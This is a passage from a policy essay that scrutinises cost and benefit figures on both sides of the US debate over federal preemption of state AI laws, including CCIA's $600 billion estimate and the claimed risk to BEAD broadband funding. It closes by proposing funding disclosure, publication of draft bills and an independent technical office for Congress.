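If state rules made customers more willing to trust AI, f could be negative. CCIA calls its estimate conservative because it uses Penn Wharton's forecast of how much AI will add to the economy, which is lower than those of Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Vanguard. That choice is cautious, but it does not make the assumption about preemption any more cautious.

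The other $39 billion is savings on federal contracts. CCIA assumes that preemption would increase the use of AI by 20 per cent at firms that supply $1.3 trillion of professional services over ten years, and that AI makes its users 15 per cent more productive. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3 per cent saving, which CCIA assumes the firms would pass on in full through lower prices. CCIA offers no evidence for the 20 per cent figure.

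Wagener, the CCIA economist who produced the $600 billion estimate, put the benefits of preemption at no more than $269 billion in another calculation, with $65 billion from contract savings and up to $204 billion from revenue. Preemption might well save companies money by sparing them conflicting rules, but the $600 billion figure is not usable evidence of how much the government would gain.

CCIA has not had much success with the figure so far. Broadband Breakfast reports that the group opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it.

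### An estimate from opponents of preemption

Opponents of the 2025 moratorium used large figures as well. Senator Cruz had tied the moratorium to BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Under a revised version, states that kept their AI laws appeared to risk losing money only from a new $500 million fund. The Center for American Progress (2025) argued that the text would likely put the whole programme at risk, 85 times as much.

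The larger figure depends on a disputed reading of the bill, and it is the most that states could have lost rather than what they probably would have lost. A state could have kept its money by suspending its AI laws. The expected loss would have been:

expected loss = money covered × share due to states that refuse × chance of losing it

If states due a quarter of the money had refused, and the government had then withheld it half of the time, the expected loss would have been about $5.3 billion with the whole programme covered, or about $63 million with only the new fund covered. The $42.5 billion figure is still useful to a governor who wants to know the worst case, but a legislator weighing the bill's likely cost would need the two expected losses.

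Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The laws ranged from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars. CCIA uses a similar count as evidence of the burden on companies. The count alone doesn't show how much the laws burden companies or protect people, since one strict law can cost companies more, or protect more people, than 50 minor ones.

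### Possible remedies

One remedy is to disclose who pays for research. American charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names. House committees require outside witnesses to disclose federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not gifts from companies or private foundations. Congress could extend the rule to cover these gifts. This would help legislators decide which claims to examine most carefully, but they would still need to see the calculations behind those claims. CCIA's members are publicly known, for example, but readers can find the weakness in its estimate only because it published its calculations.

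Officials could also publish the drafts that outsiders give them. The public has not seen what RAND wrote for the Biden White House, and it knows of Anthropic's draft bill mainly from press reports. CNA reported that a spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework Anthropic had already published. Publishing the full text would let others check this. Immediate publication might make advisers less frank or lead them to give advice by telephone. Releasing drafts once an order is signed or a bill is introduced would reduce these problems and still let researchers compare the wording.

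Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical expertise inside government and more independent funding for outside groups. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policy, participating legislators unanimously chose independent research agencies as the most effective and practical way to improve their use of evidence. They already have one, the California Health Benefits Review Program, which analyses health insurance bills for them. Congress funded its own Office of Technology Assessment until 1995.

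A similar office for AI could have told Congress within days that CCIA had credited preemption with all of AI's growth. But government experts can come under pressure too, as CAISI did when the White House told it to stop publishing. Congress could reduce that risk by having the office report to both parties' congressional leaders and giving it a legal right to publish its findings.
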